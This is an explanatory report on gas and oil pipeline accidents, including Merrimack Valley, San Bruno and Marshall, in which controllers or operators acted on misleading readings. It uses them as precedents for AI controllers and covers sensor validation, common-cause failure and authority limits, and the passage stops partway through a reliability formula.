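# Pipeline control accidents as precedents for AI that acts on a wrong measurement

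## How pipelines are measured and controlled, and three ways a reading misleads

Pipelines carry natural gas, oil and water under pressure, mostly underground. Nobody can see inside a buried pipe, so the companies that run pipelines depend on instruments for almost everything they know about the pressure and flow inside. Some instruments feed devices that open and close valves automatically. Others feed the screens and alarms of a control room, where a person decides what to do. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) is the federal agency that writes US pipeline safety rules. According to *Pipeline Safety* (2009), PHMSA's rule on control room management, pipelines carry about two-thirds of the country's domestic energy supply, and local gas distribution alone uses some 1.9 million miles of pipe.

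In several serious pipeline accidents, a device acted on a reading that no longer matched conditions in the pipe, or people dismissed an accurate reading as wrong. An AI system could make either mistake, because it can move a valve itself or interpret alarms for the operator.

### How a regulator holds pressure

A regulator is a valve that automatically opens or closes to hold the gas pressure downstream of it at a target value, called the set point. It works by feedback, using a small pipe called the sensing line that carries the gas main's pressure back to the regulator. When households light their stoves in the evening, gas leaves the main and the pressure falls. The lower pressure reaches the regulator through the sensing line, and the regulator opens wider, letting in more gas until the pressure recovers. When demand drops, the pressure rises and the regulator lets in less gas. The correction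 depends only on the gap between the set point and the reading, so nobody has to forecast demand.

The regulator opens while *y*, the reading from the sensing line, is below the set point *r*, and closes while *y* is above *r*. This drives *y* towards *r*. The regulator does not respond directly to *p*, the pressure in the pipes that supply customers, so *p* settles near the set point only as long as *y* follows *p*. Normally it does, because the sensing line joins the same main that the regulator feeds. But if *y* stays low however much gas comes through, the gap between *r* and *y* never closes, and the regulator, working as designed but with the wrong input, keeps opening until it can open no further.

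Engineers call a reading a proxy measurement when it stands in for the quantity that matters. Most pipeline readings are proxies to some degree. For example, the pressure at one point on one main commonly stands for the pressure in a whole district.

The harm a fully open regulator can do depends on the pressure difference between its two sides. The US gas industry measures pressure in pounds per square inch (psi), and writes "psig" (g for "gauge") when it measures relative to the pressure of the surrounding air. Below 1 psig it usually uses inches of water column, the pressure that holds up a column of water that many inches high. One inch of water column is 0.0361 psi, so the pressure that a household stove runs on, about 12 inches, is roughly 0.43 psi.

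The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes one old gas district in *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019). The gas company's predecessors laid the cast-iron mains in the early 1900s, and 14 regulator stations fed them. Gas reached each station at about 75 psig and left it at 12 inches of water column, so the supply pressure was more than 170 times the pressure on the customers' side.

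This was a low-pressure district, which means the gas in the street main was already at the pressure the appliances needed, so the houses had no regulators of their own. In a high-pressure district, the main runs well above what appliances can take, and every meter has a regulator with its own overpressure protection to protect the house if the pressure in the main goes wrong. Without those regulators, a failure at a low-pressure district's regulator station can send excess pressure to every customer at once, which the NTSB calls an inherent weakness of the design.

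Each station had two regulators in series, each with its own sensing line. The worker regulator normally controlled the pressure, and the monitor regulator would take over if the worker failed open. This arrangement protects customers well against one broken regulator, but much less well against a fault that affects both sensing lines.

Large stations on long-distance gas lines apply the same principle with electronics. At the Milpitas Terminal in California, which supplied San Jose and the San Francisco Peninsula, pressure transmitters converted the pressure into an electrical signal for the electronic controllers that positioned the valves. PG&E's *Submission of Pacific Gas and Electric Company* (2011), the owner's account to investigators, puts the normal pressure in the outgoing lines at about 362 psig on the day of the accident there. The transmitter serves the same purpose as the sensing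 line but, unlike that small pipe, needs electric power.

### The control room and its alarms

Pressure regulators act locally. To monitor a whole system, which may stretch over hundreds of miles, pipeline companies use supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA). A SCADA system gathers readings from the field, typically pressures, flow rates and valve positions, and displays them in a control room. It also raises an alarm when a value leaves the range the company has set.

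Control rooms differ widely in how much they can do remotely about an alarm. The control room for the Merrimack Valley, in Columbus, Ohio, received pressure readings and alarms but could not operate the gas system remotely, so its staff had to telephone a technician. PG&E's control centre in San Francisco could reposition valves and change set points at distant stations. The Canadian company Enbridge started and stopped the pumps of an oil pipeline in Michigan from a control room in Edmonton, Alberta. In all three places the staff relied on the data their instruments sent them, and PHMSA warned in its control-room rule that incorrect, late, missing or badly displayed data can cause problems even for a well-trained person.

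Oil pipelines also have a leak alarm that needs readings from more than one instrument. When a pipeline is running steadily, the company should deliver as much oil at the far end as it pumps in, apart from small changes in how much the pipe holds. A persistent shortfall suggests a leak. The NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) describes how Enbridge's software made this comparison. A computer model used live pressures, flows, temperatures and densities to calculate the expected flow and pressure in each section. The software then compared these estimates with the flow meter readings and raised a leak alarm when the volume imbalance passed a threshold.

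The software calculated the imbalance over periods of five minutes, twenty minutes and two hours, with shorter periods indicating larger leaks. The Michigan pipeline carried about 11.9 million gallons a day in 2010, or about 41,000 gallons every five minutes. At that flow, a large rupture stands out quickly, but a small leak may take hours to distinguish from ordinary meter error.

This comparison works best when the flow is steady. Starting or stopping the pumps disturbs pressures and flows all along the line and can make the calculation inaccurate. Stopping the line also clears the leak alarm, because there is no longer any flow to compare, so a cleared alarm after a shutdown is not evidence that the pipe is intact.

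The other main source of confusion is column separation. When the pressure in an oil pipeline falls low enough for the oil to vaporise, a pocket of vapour breaks the continuous column of liquid. This happens most often at high ground, where the pressure is lowest. The model is designed for a pipe full of liquid, so its estimates become inaccurate, and Enbridge's procedure treated the leak software as unreliable whenever column separation was present. But a rupture also empties part of the pipe, and the NTSB notes that any void, including one left by a large loss of oil, would produce indications of column separation in the software.

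The two diagnoses, column separation and a leak, call for opposite actions. To close a vapour pocket, the control room raises the pressure, either by shutting a valve downstream or by pumping harder from upstream. To limit a spill, it stops the pumps and closes the valves on both sides of the break. If it shuts down the line for a leak that isn't there, it loses some hours of delivery, but if it mistakes a leak for column separation, it pumps more oil into the ground.

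Someone has to decide what a leak alarm means. The 2007 edition of the American Petroleum Institute's standard for leak-detection software assumed that this would usually be a person, either the operator at the console or a support specialist. It also allowed for a separate program, an "expert system", to name the probable cause, and called such automatic evaluation desirable. It cautioned against assuming that a new alarm has the same cause as earlier ones. Gas transmission lines can have comparable leak models, but PG&E's SCADA system lacked one in 2010. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2011) urged the company to add tools for recognising and locating a break.

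### Controllers, operators and programs that learn

The sources use "controller" and "operator" inconsistently. The US rules for oil pipelines, in the eCFR's *Transportation of Hazardous Liquids by Pipeline* (the eCFR is the government's online edition of federal regulations), define a "controller" as a qualified individual who monitors and runs a pipeline from a control room. They define an "operator" as whoever owns or operates the pipeline, which may be a firm. The NTSB's Merrimack Valley report also uses "controller" for the person who answers the alarms and telephones for help, but its report on the Michigan spill calls the person at the console an "operator". PG&E uses "valve controllers" to mean electronic devices.

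In this report, "controller" has its control-engineering meaning of a device or program that adjusts equipment to hold a reading at a target, and never refers to a person. The person who watches and runs the pipeline is a control-room operator, and the firm is the pipeline company.

An ordinary controller follows a rule that an engineer wrote, such as "open when the pressure is low". A learned controller follows a rule that came from fitting data or from trial and error in simulation. For example, a program might set the pump speeds of a city's water network after practising on a computer model of that network. An AI advisor interprets readings or recommends actions, and a person decides what to do. For example, a language model might read an oil pipeline's alarms and tell the control-room operator that the most likely cause was column separation. The expert system in the 2007 standard is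 a forerunner of such advisors.

### Three ways a reading misleads

A sensor can accurately measure the pressure in the wrong place. In the Merrimack Valley of Massachusetts in 2018, a construction crew cut off an old gas main while a station's sensing lines were still connected to it. As the pressure in the abandoned pipe fell, the regulators opened fully and sent high-pressure gas into people's homes. In the notation above, *y* was an accurate reading of the abandoned pipe but no longer followed *p*.

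A reading can also be false, and equipment can still act on it. Before a gas line with a defective weld burst at San Bruno, California, in 2010, the pressure transmitters at the Milpitas Terminal lost power and the regulating valves opened, raising the pressure in the line. The valves had lost their signal rather than received a wrong number, but the effect was the same as that of a very low reading. The NTSB's preliminary report (2010) states that the valves moved to fully open "as designed". PG&E adds that the power failure also made a large share of the terminal's values on the control room's screens inaccurate.

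People can also disbelieve a correct reading. After an oil pipeline ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, in 2010, Enbridge's control-room staff attributed correct leak alarms to column separation and restarted the line twice. They learned of the spill from an outside caller more than 17 hours after the rupture.

The cases seem to support opposite conclusions about human override. In the Merrimack Valley and at Milpitas, equipment moved valves the wrong way and nothing checked whether its input still made sense, which is a reason to give a person the power to step in. People at Marshall had that power and used it to dismiss software that was right, so there is also a case for limiting it. An instruction to overrule any reading that looks wrong would not resolve this conflict, because the alarms at Marshall did look wrong to the staff on duty. All three cases lacked a sound judgement of whether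 the reading still described the pipe, and it is hard to say who or what should make that judgement.

People disagree about what lesson to draw from these accidents. Some would have a controller check its measurement before acting on it. Others would put hard limits on what a controller can do to the plant, whatever it calculates. A third group would leave the decision to a person when readings are in doubt, while a fourth would have equipment shut the line down automatically when signals conflict. A fifth group thinks the organisation failed in its planning, records or training, and that the controller was only where the failure showed. Much of the disagreement is about whether learned controllers share the weakness of the old regulators, and who judges best when signals conflict.

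## The case for checking the measurement before acting on it

A controller can do harm while all its parts are working if its reading comes from the wrong pipe. One response to the pipeline accidents is a strict rule that a controller may act on a reading only when there is current evidence that the reading describes what it controls. The evidence could come from a second gauge, a calculation, or a technician who has traced the sensing line underground. On this view, the quality of the controller matters much less, because a better formula does not correct a wrong input.

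The 2018 Merrimack Valley accident best supports checking the measurement before acting on it. Later tests found no deficiency in either of the regulators that let the gas through, and the NTSB ruled out their condition as a factor.

### The sequence at Winthrop Avenue

In 2016 Columbia Gas of Massachusetts began replacing old cast-iron mains around South Union Street in Lawrence. By the end of that year it had laid a new plastic main and connected it to the district. The regulator station at Winthrop Avenue, at the south end of the project, now fed both mains, but its two sensing lines still ran to the old one. This did not affect the readings at first, because the two mains were open to each other and had practically the same pressure. City restrictions related to street paving then held up the project for more than a year, and the sensing lines stayed on the old main.

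On 13 September 2018, a crew at Salem Street, at the north end of the project and about half a mile from the station, finished connecting the new main to the side streets and began the last step, abandoning the cast-iron main. The project had already included 12 tie-ins, which join new pipe to existing pipe, but this was the first job that took the old main out of use. Shortly before 4 pm, the crew closed the valves on a 2-inch bypass pipe between the two mains, then cut it.

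The cast-iron main was no longer being fed, so its pressure began to fall, as the crew intended. According to the NTSB's *Natural Gas Distribution System Project Development and Review* (2018), an urgent report two months after the accident, a drop of about a quarter of an inch of water column (0.01 psi) was enough to make the regulators open further. The extra gas went into the plastic main and could not reach the sensing lines. The pressure in the old main kept falling, and both regulators kept opening until they were fully open. Gas at about 75 psig could then flow freely into a district that ran at 12 inches of water column. The *Incident Report* (2022) from the Massachusetts Department of Public Utilities, the state agency that oversees gas companies, gives a higher upstream pressure of about 90 psig.

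Within minutes the crew saw the gauge on the plastic main rise above the expected values, and a fitting blew off into a worker's hand. At 5:19 pm, well after a technician had shut off the regulators at Winthrop Avenue, a gauge at a house near the work site still showed 2.5 psi, nearly six times the normal pressure. The fires and explosions damaged 131 structures, killed an 18-year-old man, and sent 22 people to hospital.

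The Massachusetts Department of Public Utilities attributes the overpressure to a "false" reading of no pressure. The quotation marks are the department's, and they are apt because the reading was accurate for the cast-iron main. But the station was laid out on the assumption that the customers' pipes were at the same pressure as the main, which was no longer true.

### Why the valve opens all the way

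Two equations are enough to derive the failure. As before, *p* is the pressure in the pipes that supply customers, *y* is the reading and *r* is the set point. Let *u* be the valve opening, from 0 (shut) to 1 (fully open). The pressure changes according to

*dp/dt = au − bp*

The term *au* is the gas coming in. The upstream pressure is so much higher than *p* that the inflow depends almost entirely on the valve opening. The term *bp* is the gas going out through customers' appliances, which burn more when the pressure is higher. When more people cook or heat their homes, *b* increases. The regulator moves the valve according to

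*du/dt = k(r − y)*

where the constant *k* sets how fast it moves.

Suppose first that the sensing line is on the right main, so that *y = p*. The system can rest only when neither *p* nor *u* is changing. The second equation then requires *p = r*, and the first requires *u = br/a*, which is the opening that just replaces what customers burn. To check that the system returns to this point after a disturbance, write *e* for the gap *p − r* and combine the equations:

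*d²e/dt² + b(de/dt) + ake = 0*

This is also the equation of a weight on a spring with friction. Since *a*, *b* and *k* are all positive, the gap shrinks toward zero, perhaps after a few swings. If demand changes, the valve settles at a different opening, but *p* still returns to *r*.

Now suppose that a crew cuts off the main with the sensing line on it, and that the pressure there decays from the set point towards zero as *y = re*<sup>−*ct*</sup>. The valve equation becomes

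*du/dt = kr(1 − e*<sup>−*ct*</sup>*)*

The customers' pressure *p* no longer appears in the equation. The right-hand side is zero at the moment of the cut and positive afterwards, so the valve opens and never closes again. Its speed rises towards *kr*, so it is fully open within a finite time. From then on *u* = 1 and *p* climbs towards *a/b*. If the valve normally holds 12 inches when it is one-tenth open, *a/b* is 120 inches, or about 4.3 psi.

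That figure is only an illustration, because the real district had 14 stations. Regulators elsewhere could respond to the rising pressure by closing, which would stop them from adding gas but would not remove any.

The old main's loss of pressure matters as well as the cut. If the main had held exactly 12 inches, the valve would have stayed where it was and *p* would have drifted with demand. In this model, a steady reading of 11.9 inches would still have driven the valve fully open, though more slowly, and a steady 12.1 would have shut it and cut off the customers' gas. An abandoned main loses pressure because nothing feeds it, so its reading drives the valve open, which is the dangerous direction.

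The same argument applies to any rule that moves the valve using only the current reading, whether an engineer wrote the rule or a program learned it, because *p* is missing from it just as it is from *k(r − y)*. To do better, a controller would need other information, such as the reading from a second gauge or a record of how the first reading responded to the controller's past valve movements.

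### How real regulators differ from the model

In the model, the valve keeps moving as long as any gap remains. A spring regulator is simpler. *Fundamentals of Pressure Regulators* (Mueller, 2023) explains that a spring pushes the valve open and the downstream pressure, acting on a diaphragm, pushes it closed. The opening therefore depends on the size of the gap at that moment. A high flow needs a wide opening, which requires a somewhat lower pressure, so the outlet pressure falls a little below the set point as demand grows, an effect engineers call droop.

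The regulators at Winthrop Avenue had pilots, small regulators that amplify a slight change in pressure and use the amplified pressure to move the main valve. Mueller gives 50 to 1 as a common value for this amplification, or gain, and defines the proportional band as its inverse, the percentage drop in pressure that takes the regulator through its full range. With a gain of 50, the band is 2%, which benefits customers by keeping their pressure within 2% of the set point at any flow the regulator can handle.

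By the same arithmetic, the regulator is very sensitive to a wrong reading. On a 12-inch set point, 2% is 0.24 inches, so the valve would be fully open at a reading of 11.76 inches. That is close to the quarter-inch drop at which the Winthrop Avenue regulators began to open further. Mueller's figure is general and may not fit that model, but if it roughly does, the valves could have been wide open while the reading still looked ordinary.

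Some small regulators have no external sensing line and measure pressure inside their own body. Emerson Exchange 365's *How does a direct operated pressure regulator work*, an article on a manufacturer's user forum, points out that such a regulator does not control the true downstream pressure, since it never measures it. Designers place the internal sensing tube so that the resulting error, called boost, offsets the droop. Engineers chose this proxy deliberately and have measured its error, so it would probably satisfy a sensible version of the rule, which cannot require a perfect reading, only one whose error somebody knows and can tolerate.

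Larger regulators usually measure pressure further downstream. Emerson's *Regulator Troubleshooting* advises connecting the sensing line to a straight run of pipe, at least six pipe diameters past any elbow, meter or valve. *Merrimack Valley Gas Explosions* (Crump, 2023) explains that a station like Winthrop Avenue needs this distance because turbulence near the valve spoils the measurement and because, with two regulators in series, the pressure just downstream of the first depends on what the second is doing. Moving the measuring point away from the valve therefore makes the reading more accurate in normal operation, but it also puts the measuring point on a length of pipe that somebody can later disconnect.

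The gas industry knew about this failure. The Emerson guide lists a disconnected control line (another name for a sensing line) among the causes of high outlet pressure and states that the regulator will then stay fully open. NiSource, the parent of Columbia Gas, had described the same failure in a 2015 notice to its staff, which covered lines that were intact but isolated.

### El Paso and Centralia

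Gas companies had lost control of districts this way before. On 9 August 1977, a street crew of the Southern Union Gas Company was replacing a section of 10-inch cast-iron main in El Paso, Texas. The main ran at 6 ounces per square inch, a little over 10 inches of water column, and the station that fed it received gas at 20 psig. The crew closed two valves about 70 feet apart, blocked the section off from the station with a plug called a stopple, and ran a 2-inch bypass around the work to keep customers supplied.

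The section between the valves held the sensing lines of both the station's regulator and its monitor. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation P-77-43* (1977) records that the company knew this but apparently did not see the danger. When the pressure in the section fell, the regulators opened, and high-pressure gas entered more than 750 customers' service lines across seven blocks. Pilot lights and burners flared up and set fire to things nearby. After an estimated 4 to 7 minutes, the sound of rushing gas alerted the crew, who opened the stopple, which reconnected the sensing lines to the live main. The accident caused a few minor injuries and some minor damage. Nobody knows how high the pressure went, because a recording gauge seven blocks away ran off its chart at 12 ounces, twice the normal pressure.

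In Centralia, Missouri, on 28 January 1982, a city worker clearing a ditch with a backhoe tore apart a three-quarter-inch steel sensing line next to a regulator station. The line was buried about a foot below the bottom of the ditch. Once it was open to the air, the pressure reading dropped to zero, although the main was still full. The regulator opened wide and let gas at 47 psig into a system that normally ran at 11 inches of water column, more than 100 times its usual pressure. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations P-82-38 and -39* (1982) report that 167 buildings were affected, with 12 destroyed and 32 moderately to heavily damaged. Five people received minor injuries. A relief valve should have vented the excess gas, but somebody had left it shut off.

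The El Paso accident was almost the same as the one in Lawrence 41 years later. In Centralia, by contrast, the sensing line itself broke, which is easier to detect. In 2014, a NiSource crew digging up a leak in Frankfort, Kentucky, uncovered a 1-inch pipe and narrowly avoided hitting it. The crew had to telephone a colleague to learn that it was a sensing line.

Still, most overpressure accidents do not begin with a wrong reading. Of the seven earlier accidents the NTSB reviewed from its own files, only El Paso and Centralia involved a lost sensing line. In Gary, Mansfield and Chicago, workers let high-pressure gas into the low-pressure pipes by another route. In Burlington, Iowa, a bulldozer struck the station and damaged the regulator. In East Boston, water from a broken main flooded a regulator and held its valve open. Even a perfect check on the measurement would not have prevented these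 five accidents.

### Ways of checking a reading

Sensor validation is the process of deciding whether to trust an instrument. Methods range from checks of a single reading, which take very little effort, to comparisons that require other instruments and some knowledge of the pipe network.

The simplest check is a range check, which rejects any value that the pipe could not plausibly have. For a district kept at 12 inches of water column, the limits might be 8 and 16 inches. At Centralia this would have caught the fault at once, because the reading went straight to zero. It responds too late when the regulator is sensing an abandoned main, because the pressure there falls gradually and the check accepts every reading until it drops below 8 inches. A regulator with a gain of 50 is fully open long before that.

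A rate check rejects changes that are too fast to be real. It would also have caught the problem at Centralia, where the pressure in the line vanished almost instantly. It is unreliable when a main leaks down over several minutes, because the evening rise in demand also lowers the pressure. As Crump points out, a regulator cannot distinguish a fall in pressure caused by heavy demand from a fall in an abandoned line.

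A controller can also watch how the reading responds to the valve. In the model above, opening the valve from 10% to 11% should eventually raise the pressure by 1.2 inches. If the controller opens the valve and the reading keeps falling, either demand is growing faster than supply or the reading no longer reflects the pressure in the pipe. A controller could test this deliberately with small valve movements, and nobody would need to know where the sensing line runs. But in a district with many stations, the other regulators would close slightly to compensate, and the response could be too small to see.

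Voting uses several sensors on the same quantity. With three sensors the controller typically takes the middle value, so that one broken sensor cannot mislead it. Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of being wrong, and that their faults are independent. The chance that at least two of the three are wrong is

3 × 0.01² − 2 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 3 in 10,000, a large improvement on 1 in 100. Everything depends on the word "independent". If a single event has a 1% chance of disabling all three sensors, voting still leaves at least that 1%. Engineers call such an event a common-cause failure, and isolating the cast-iron main was one.

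In the most powerful method, the controller, or a computer beside it, predicts the reading from other instruments and stops using the actual reading when the two differ by more than a threshold. The threshold has to be wide enough to allow for ordinary errors. A check that runs every second runs about 31.5 million times a year, so even a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm each time would interrupt the controller about 31 times a year. Widening the threshold reduces these interruptions but delays the detection of wrong readings.

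After the Centralia accident, the NTSB recommended something close to such a check. Its *Safety Recommendations P-82-32 through -36* (1982) note that pressure in the low-pressure system jumped while pressure in the high-pressure pipe feeding it fell from 47 to 40 psig. Together, these changes point to a wide-open regulator, which lowers the pressure upstream and raises it downstream. If the company had sent both readings to its dispatching centre, with an alarm, the dispatcher would have recognised the overpressure immediately.

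Joe Weiss, an engineer who specialises in control-system security, argued in Control Global's *The Columbia Gas natural gas pipeline ruptures were process sensor-related* (2018) that existing sensor monitoring would not have caught the problem in the Merrimack Valley, because no sensor had failed. This is true of any check that looks only for faulty instruments. But comparing readings from different pipes can reveal a problem even when every instrument works, and the district had the gauges to do this.

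### A comparison with the Merrimack Valley readings

At 4:04 pm on the day of the accident, a SCADA point at the South Lawrence regulator station showed 15.02 inches of water column. Suppose the sensing lines at Winthrop Avenue were reading close to zero by then, and a controller could see both values. Suppose also that pipe friction normally accounts for up to 1 inch of difference between the two places, and that each gauge may be off by half an inch. A reasonable threshold is then 2 inches. The difference is about 15 inches, so the check fails and the controller should stop opening the valve.

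The comparison would probably have failed sooner than that. SCADA recorded the first sudden rise at 3:57. Readings of 11 inches on one gauge and 13.1 on the other would differ by more than the threshold, although neither would look alarming alone.

When two gauges disagree, other evidence is needed to tell which is right. At Winthrop Avenue, by far the best explanation is that the SCADA point was right, the customers' pipes were over pressure, and the sensing lines were on some other pipe. The Massachusetts Department of Public Utilities gives the set points of the two Winthrop Avenue regulators as 11 and 14 inches. If other stations had similar settings, the SCADA reading of 15.02 inches would mean that some regulator was letting in gas it should have held back. A minute later, a second SCADA point, in Andover, showed an even higher pressure, 16.94 inches. And if the main had been at zero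 with the valve wide open and 75 psig behind it, there would have to have been an enormous break nearby, which would hardly have raised the pressure elsewhere in the district.

Voting would have led to the opposite conclusion. The two sensing lines wrongly read 0 and the one SCADA point correctly read 15.02, so a controller that took the middle of the three values would have used 0 and left the valve open. Adding an independent gauge therefore helps only if the controller stops when the readings disagree, or counts the two sensing lines as one vote because they share a pipe.

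The equipment at Winthrop Avenue could not make such a comparison, because pilot-operated regulators work on gas pressure alone and have no input for a distant gauge. To add one, the company would need a transmitter, a link and an electronic controller. All three need power, and a loss of power opened the valves at Milpitas in 2010. The check therefore introduces new faults, but a designer can plan for them.

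The rule also needs a fallback. A valve is always in some position, so a controller that does not act still affects the pressure. If it holds the valve at its last trusted opening, the model gives *p = au/b*, and the pressure doubles to 24 inches if demand halves. Holding the valve there might be safe for some minutes, but not overnight. If the controller closes the valve instead, customers may lose gas in winter.

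US policy has moved some way towards comparison. PHMSA's advisory bulletin *Overpressure Protection on Low-Pressure Natural Gas Distribution Systems* (2020) suggested several protections to gas companies, including sending pressure readings from regulator stations to the control room, so that staff learn of a failure immediately, and keeping complete and accurate records of where every sensing line runs. PHMSA's *Safety of Gas Distribution Pipelines and Other Pipeline Safety Initiatives* (2023) proposed a rule that, S&P Global reported, would require new, replaced or relocated stations on low-pressure systems to have devices that can alert the company to an overpressure in real time. The requirement would not apply to existing stations that stay as they are.

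According to ITS Training (2026), PHMSA's advisory committee did not take up the rule until May 2026, when it passed seven votes on it unanimously, five of them with conditions. In its July schedule, PHMSA (2026) planned to publish the final rule on 14 December 2026, more than eight years after the accident.

### Faults that no check on the data can reveal

Comparing gauges cannot reveal an error they all share, and better software cannot change that. Suppose three gauges should all show the pressure *p*, but their errors are *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃, so they read *p + f*₁, *p + f*₂ and *p + f*₃. A check that compares them subtracts one reading from another, which cancels *p* and leaves only differences such as *f*₁ − *f*₂. When all the errors are equal, every difference is zero and the check passes, however large the errors are. This happens if a technician calibrates all the gauges against the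 same faulty reference. It also happened at Winthrop Avenue, where the two sensing lines were on the same abandoned main and their readings stayed equal as the pressure in it fell.

Predictions from a model of the network have the same weakness in a less obvious form. The model can reveal a fault only if the readings don't fit any combination of pressure and demand that the network could have. A fault that changes the readings exactly as a real rise in demand would is indistinguishable from that rise. Adding instruments of different kinds, such as flow meters and upstream gauges, reduces the number of faults that can go undetected this way, but some always remain.

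Comparing readings also depends on an accurate record of which pipe each instrument is on, so that record has to be checked first. At Lawrence, a gauge on the plastic main would have exposed the fault, but a gauge on the abandoned cast-iron main would have confirmed the wrong reading. The two mains ran along the same street. If the company's map had shown a gauge on the cast-iron main as being on the plastic one, software using that map would have treated two matching readings from the abandoned main as proof that both were right. Such an error is a realistic concern because Columbia Gas's electronic records of its sensing lines were incomplete.

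The hardest faults to detect are those that have not yet affected any reading. From late 2016 until the afternoon of the accident, the sensing lines were on a main that the company intended to abandon. That main was open to the plastic main, so every gauge in the district read as it would have if the sensing lines had been on the plastic one. No calculation on those readings could have shown which main the lines were on, and a program trained on two years of them would have learned that the measurement was reliable. The crew told a manager that they had confirmed normal pressure throughout the system before removing the bypass. Their check was sound, but the network they had checked changed a few minutes later.

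A reading that has passed its checks needs checking again whenever someone changes the pipes. In 2018 the NTSB recommended that NiSource continually monitor main pressures during such work. This monitoring would expose a disconnected sensing line soon after the cut. Speed matters because the El Paso overpressure lasted only 4 to 7 minutes and still started fires.

Someone has to inspect the pipes to find the fault before the cut. Columbia Gas did this in early 2019 in the neighbouring North Lawrence district, which had similar stations but was not affected by the accident. According to the Massachusetts Department of Public Utilities, the work included checking the station drawings against the equipment and verifying every sensing line from point to point. NiSource told the NTSB that it had located, marked and mapped the sensing lines at all 2,072 of its low-pressure regulator runs.

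## The case for limits that hold whatever the controller believes

Some wrong readings will pass every check, because gauges can share an error and a crew can cut off a main minutes after somebody has verified it. Some engineers therefore worry less about the reading and more about what a controller can do with it. They want an authority limit, which bounds what the controller can do to the pipes whatever it calculates. The limit must not depend on the controller's own reading, because one fault could then defeat both the controller and the limit.

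The events at the Milpitas Terminal in 2010 are the best evidence for this view, but they also show its main weakness. False signals caused the terminal's valves to open fully. Backup valves then held the pressure close to the limit PG&E had set, but a pipe 39 miles away still burst.

### The backup valves at Milpitas

On the afternoon of 9 September 2010, PG&E workers were working on the terminal's uninterruptible power supply, which keeps instruments running when mains power fails. According to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the state agency that oversees PG&E, a short circuit at 5:21 pm cut the power to devices that measured pipeline pressure. Their supply was delivering about 7 volts or less instead of 24.

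The NTSB's preliminary report described the result as a lost signal to the regulating valve. Its final report, in 2011, placed the fault one step earlier. The pressure transmitters, short of power, sent false low-pressure signals, and the electronic controllers responded by opening the valves. The controllers therefore acted on a wrong measurement, as the regulators in the Merrimack Valley would in 2018.

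The line also had a backup valve that served as a monitor regulator. Gas pressure operated it directly, without electronic input, so the electrical fault could not affect it. As the pressure rose, this valve closed far enough to hold the line at about 386 psig. The CPUC gives a peak of at least 396 psig. Such valves take time to move, which probably explains the difference.

| Pressure (psig) | What the figure refers to |
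|---|---|
| 362 | Normal pressure in the lines leaving the terminal that day |
| 375 | Specified maximum operating pressure of the line that burst |
| 386 | Pressure at which the backup valve held the line, and the highest reading just upstream of the break |
| 396 | Peak after the short circuit |
| 400 | Maximum allowable pressure, according to PG&E |

The pipe burst in San Bruno at about 6:11 pm, 50 minutes after the short circuit. The break threw a 28-foot, roughly 3,000-pound length of pipe 100 feet. According to the NTSB's summary of the investigation, the fire killed eight people, destroyed 38 homes and damaged 70. PHMSA later reported that PG&E put the property damage at more than $220 million.

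### A limit set for a different pipe

The pressure at the break was only about 7% above normal, and below the 400 psig that PG&E considered safe. A simple formula shows why 400 psig looked cautious. Gas at pressure *P* stretches the wall of a pipe of diameter *D* and wall thickness *t* with a stress of

*S = PD/2t*

PG&E's records described steel pipe 30 inches in diameter, with a wall 0.375 inches thick, made of a grade that yields, or begins to stretch permanently, at 42,000 psi. In pipe matching that description, a pressure of 386 psig produces a stress of 15,440 psi, which is 37% of the yield stress. The pressure would have to reach 1,050 psig before the wall began to yield.

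The pipe in the ground was different, because the length that burst included four short pieces, each less than 4 feet long, welded end to end. The NTSB traced the rupture to PG&E's relocation of the line in 1956, when poor quality control let in a badly welded section with a visible flaw in its seam. By the formula, the stress in a seam joined through only a third of the wall's thickness reaches 42,000 psi at 350 psig, which is less than the line's normal pressure. Real welds and cracks don't follow so simple a rule, so this figure only illustrates how far a bad seam can lower the safe limit.

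A pressure test would probably have exposed the flaw. The company fills the pipe with water and raises the pressure above the working limit, often to 1.25 or 1.5 times that limit, which for this pipe would mean 500 to 600 psig. State and federal rules exempted existing pipelines from this test, and the NTSB found that the exemptions contributed to the accident. The first federal rules, in 1970, let a company set an old line's maximum pressure at the highest it had carried in the previous five years.

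This made the limit a proxy as well. A pressure that the line had withstood in the 1960s was taken as a measure of its strength in 2010, although the flaw had been growing since. Neither a live instrument nor a more reliable backup valve could have corrected that.

San Bruno therefore supports authority limits only in part. The backup valve protected against a false reading at 5:21 that afternoon, but not against a 54-year-old mistake. The second kind of mistake is at least easier to look for, because a pipe's strength changes slowly and a company can test it whenever it chooses. PHMSA has since narrowed the exemption. Its 2019 rule for gas transmission lines requires companies to reconfirm the maximum pressure of many older pipelines, with half the mileage due by 2028 and the rest by 2035.

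### Two regulators on one main

In the Merrimack Valley, the backup failed although the permitted pressure was correct. Federal rules require that no single incident, such as a vault explosion or a vehicle collision, disable both a district regulator and the device that protects against its failure. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers code also requires that damage to one sensing line not disable both. The Winthrop Avenue station had separate sensing lines for its worker and monitor regulators, and it met both requirements.

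But both lines ran to the same main, so one cut defeated both regulators. The NTSB calls this a common mode failure, a form of common-cause failure. Columbia Gas had considered only excavator damage as a threat to its sensing lines, and the rule-writers' examples were similar. A crew that closes a valve half a mile away damages nothing, so neither the rule nor the company's precautions covered it.

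Regulators in series can fail together in other ways. In January 2018, eight months before the accident, someone investigating a service complaint in Longmeadow, Massachusetts, found 2 psig in a system meant to run at 14 inches of water column, or about 0.5 psig. Debris had collected on the seats of both the worker and the monitor, so neither could close fully. The Longmeadow system belonged to the same parent company, NiSource. In the 1969 accident at Burlington, Iowa, a bulldozer wrecked the worker and the monitor came into action, but it could not hold back gas at 55 psig, and the pressure reached an estimated four to five times normal.

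An example with illustrative numbers shows how much protection two devices lose when they have even a little in common. Suppose each device has a 1 in 100 chance of being out of order when it is needed. That is roughly the chance for a device that is inspected annually and fails unnoticed once in 50 years, because the average fault lasts half a year before an inspector finds it. US rules require companies to inspect such devices at least once each calendar year.

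If the failures are independent, both devices are out of order 1 time in 10,000. Now let a fraction β of each device's failures come from causes that disable both. Writing *p* for the 1 in 100, the chance that both fail is

β*p* + [(1 − β)*p*]²

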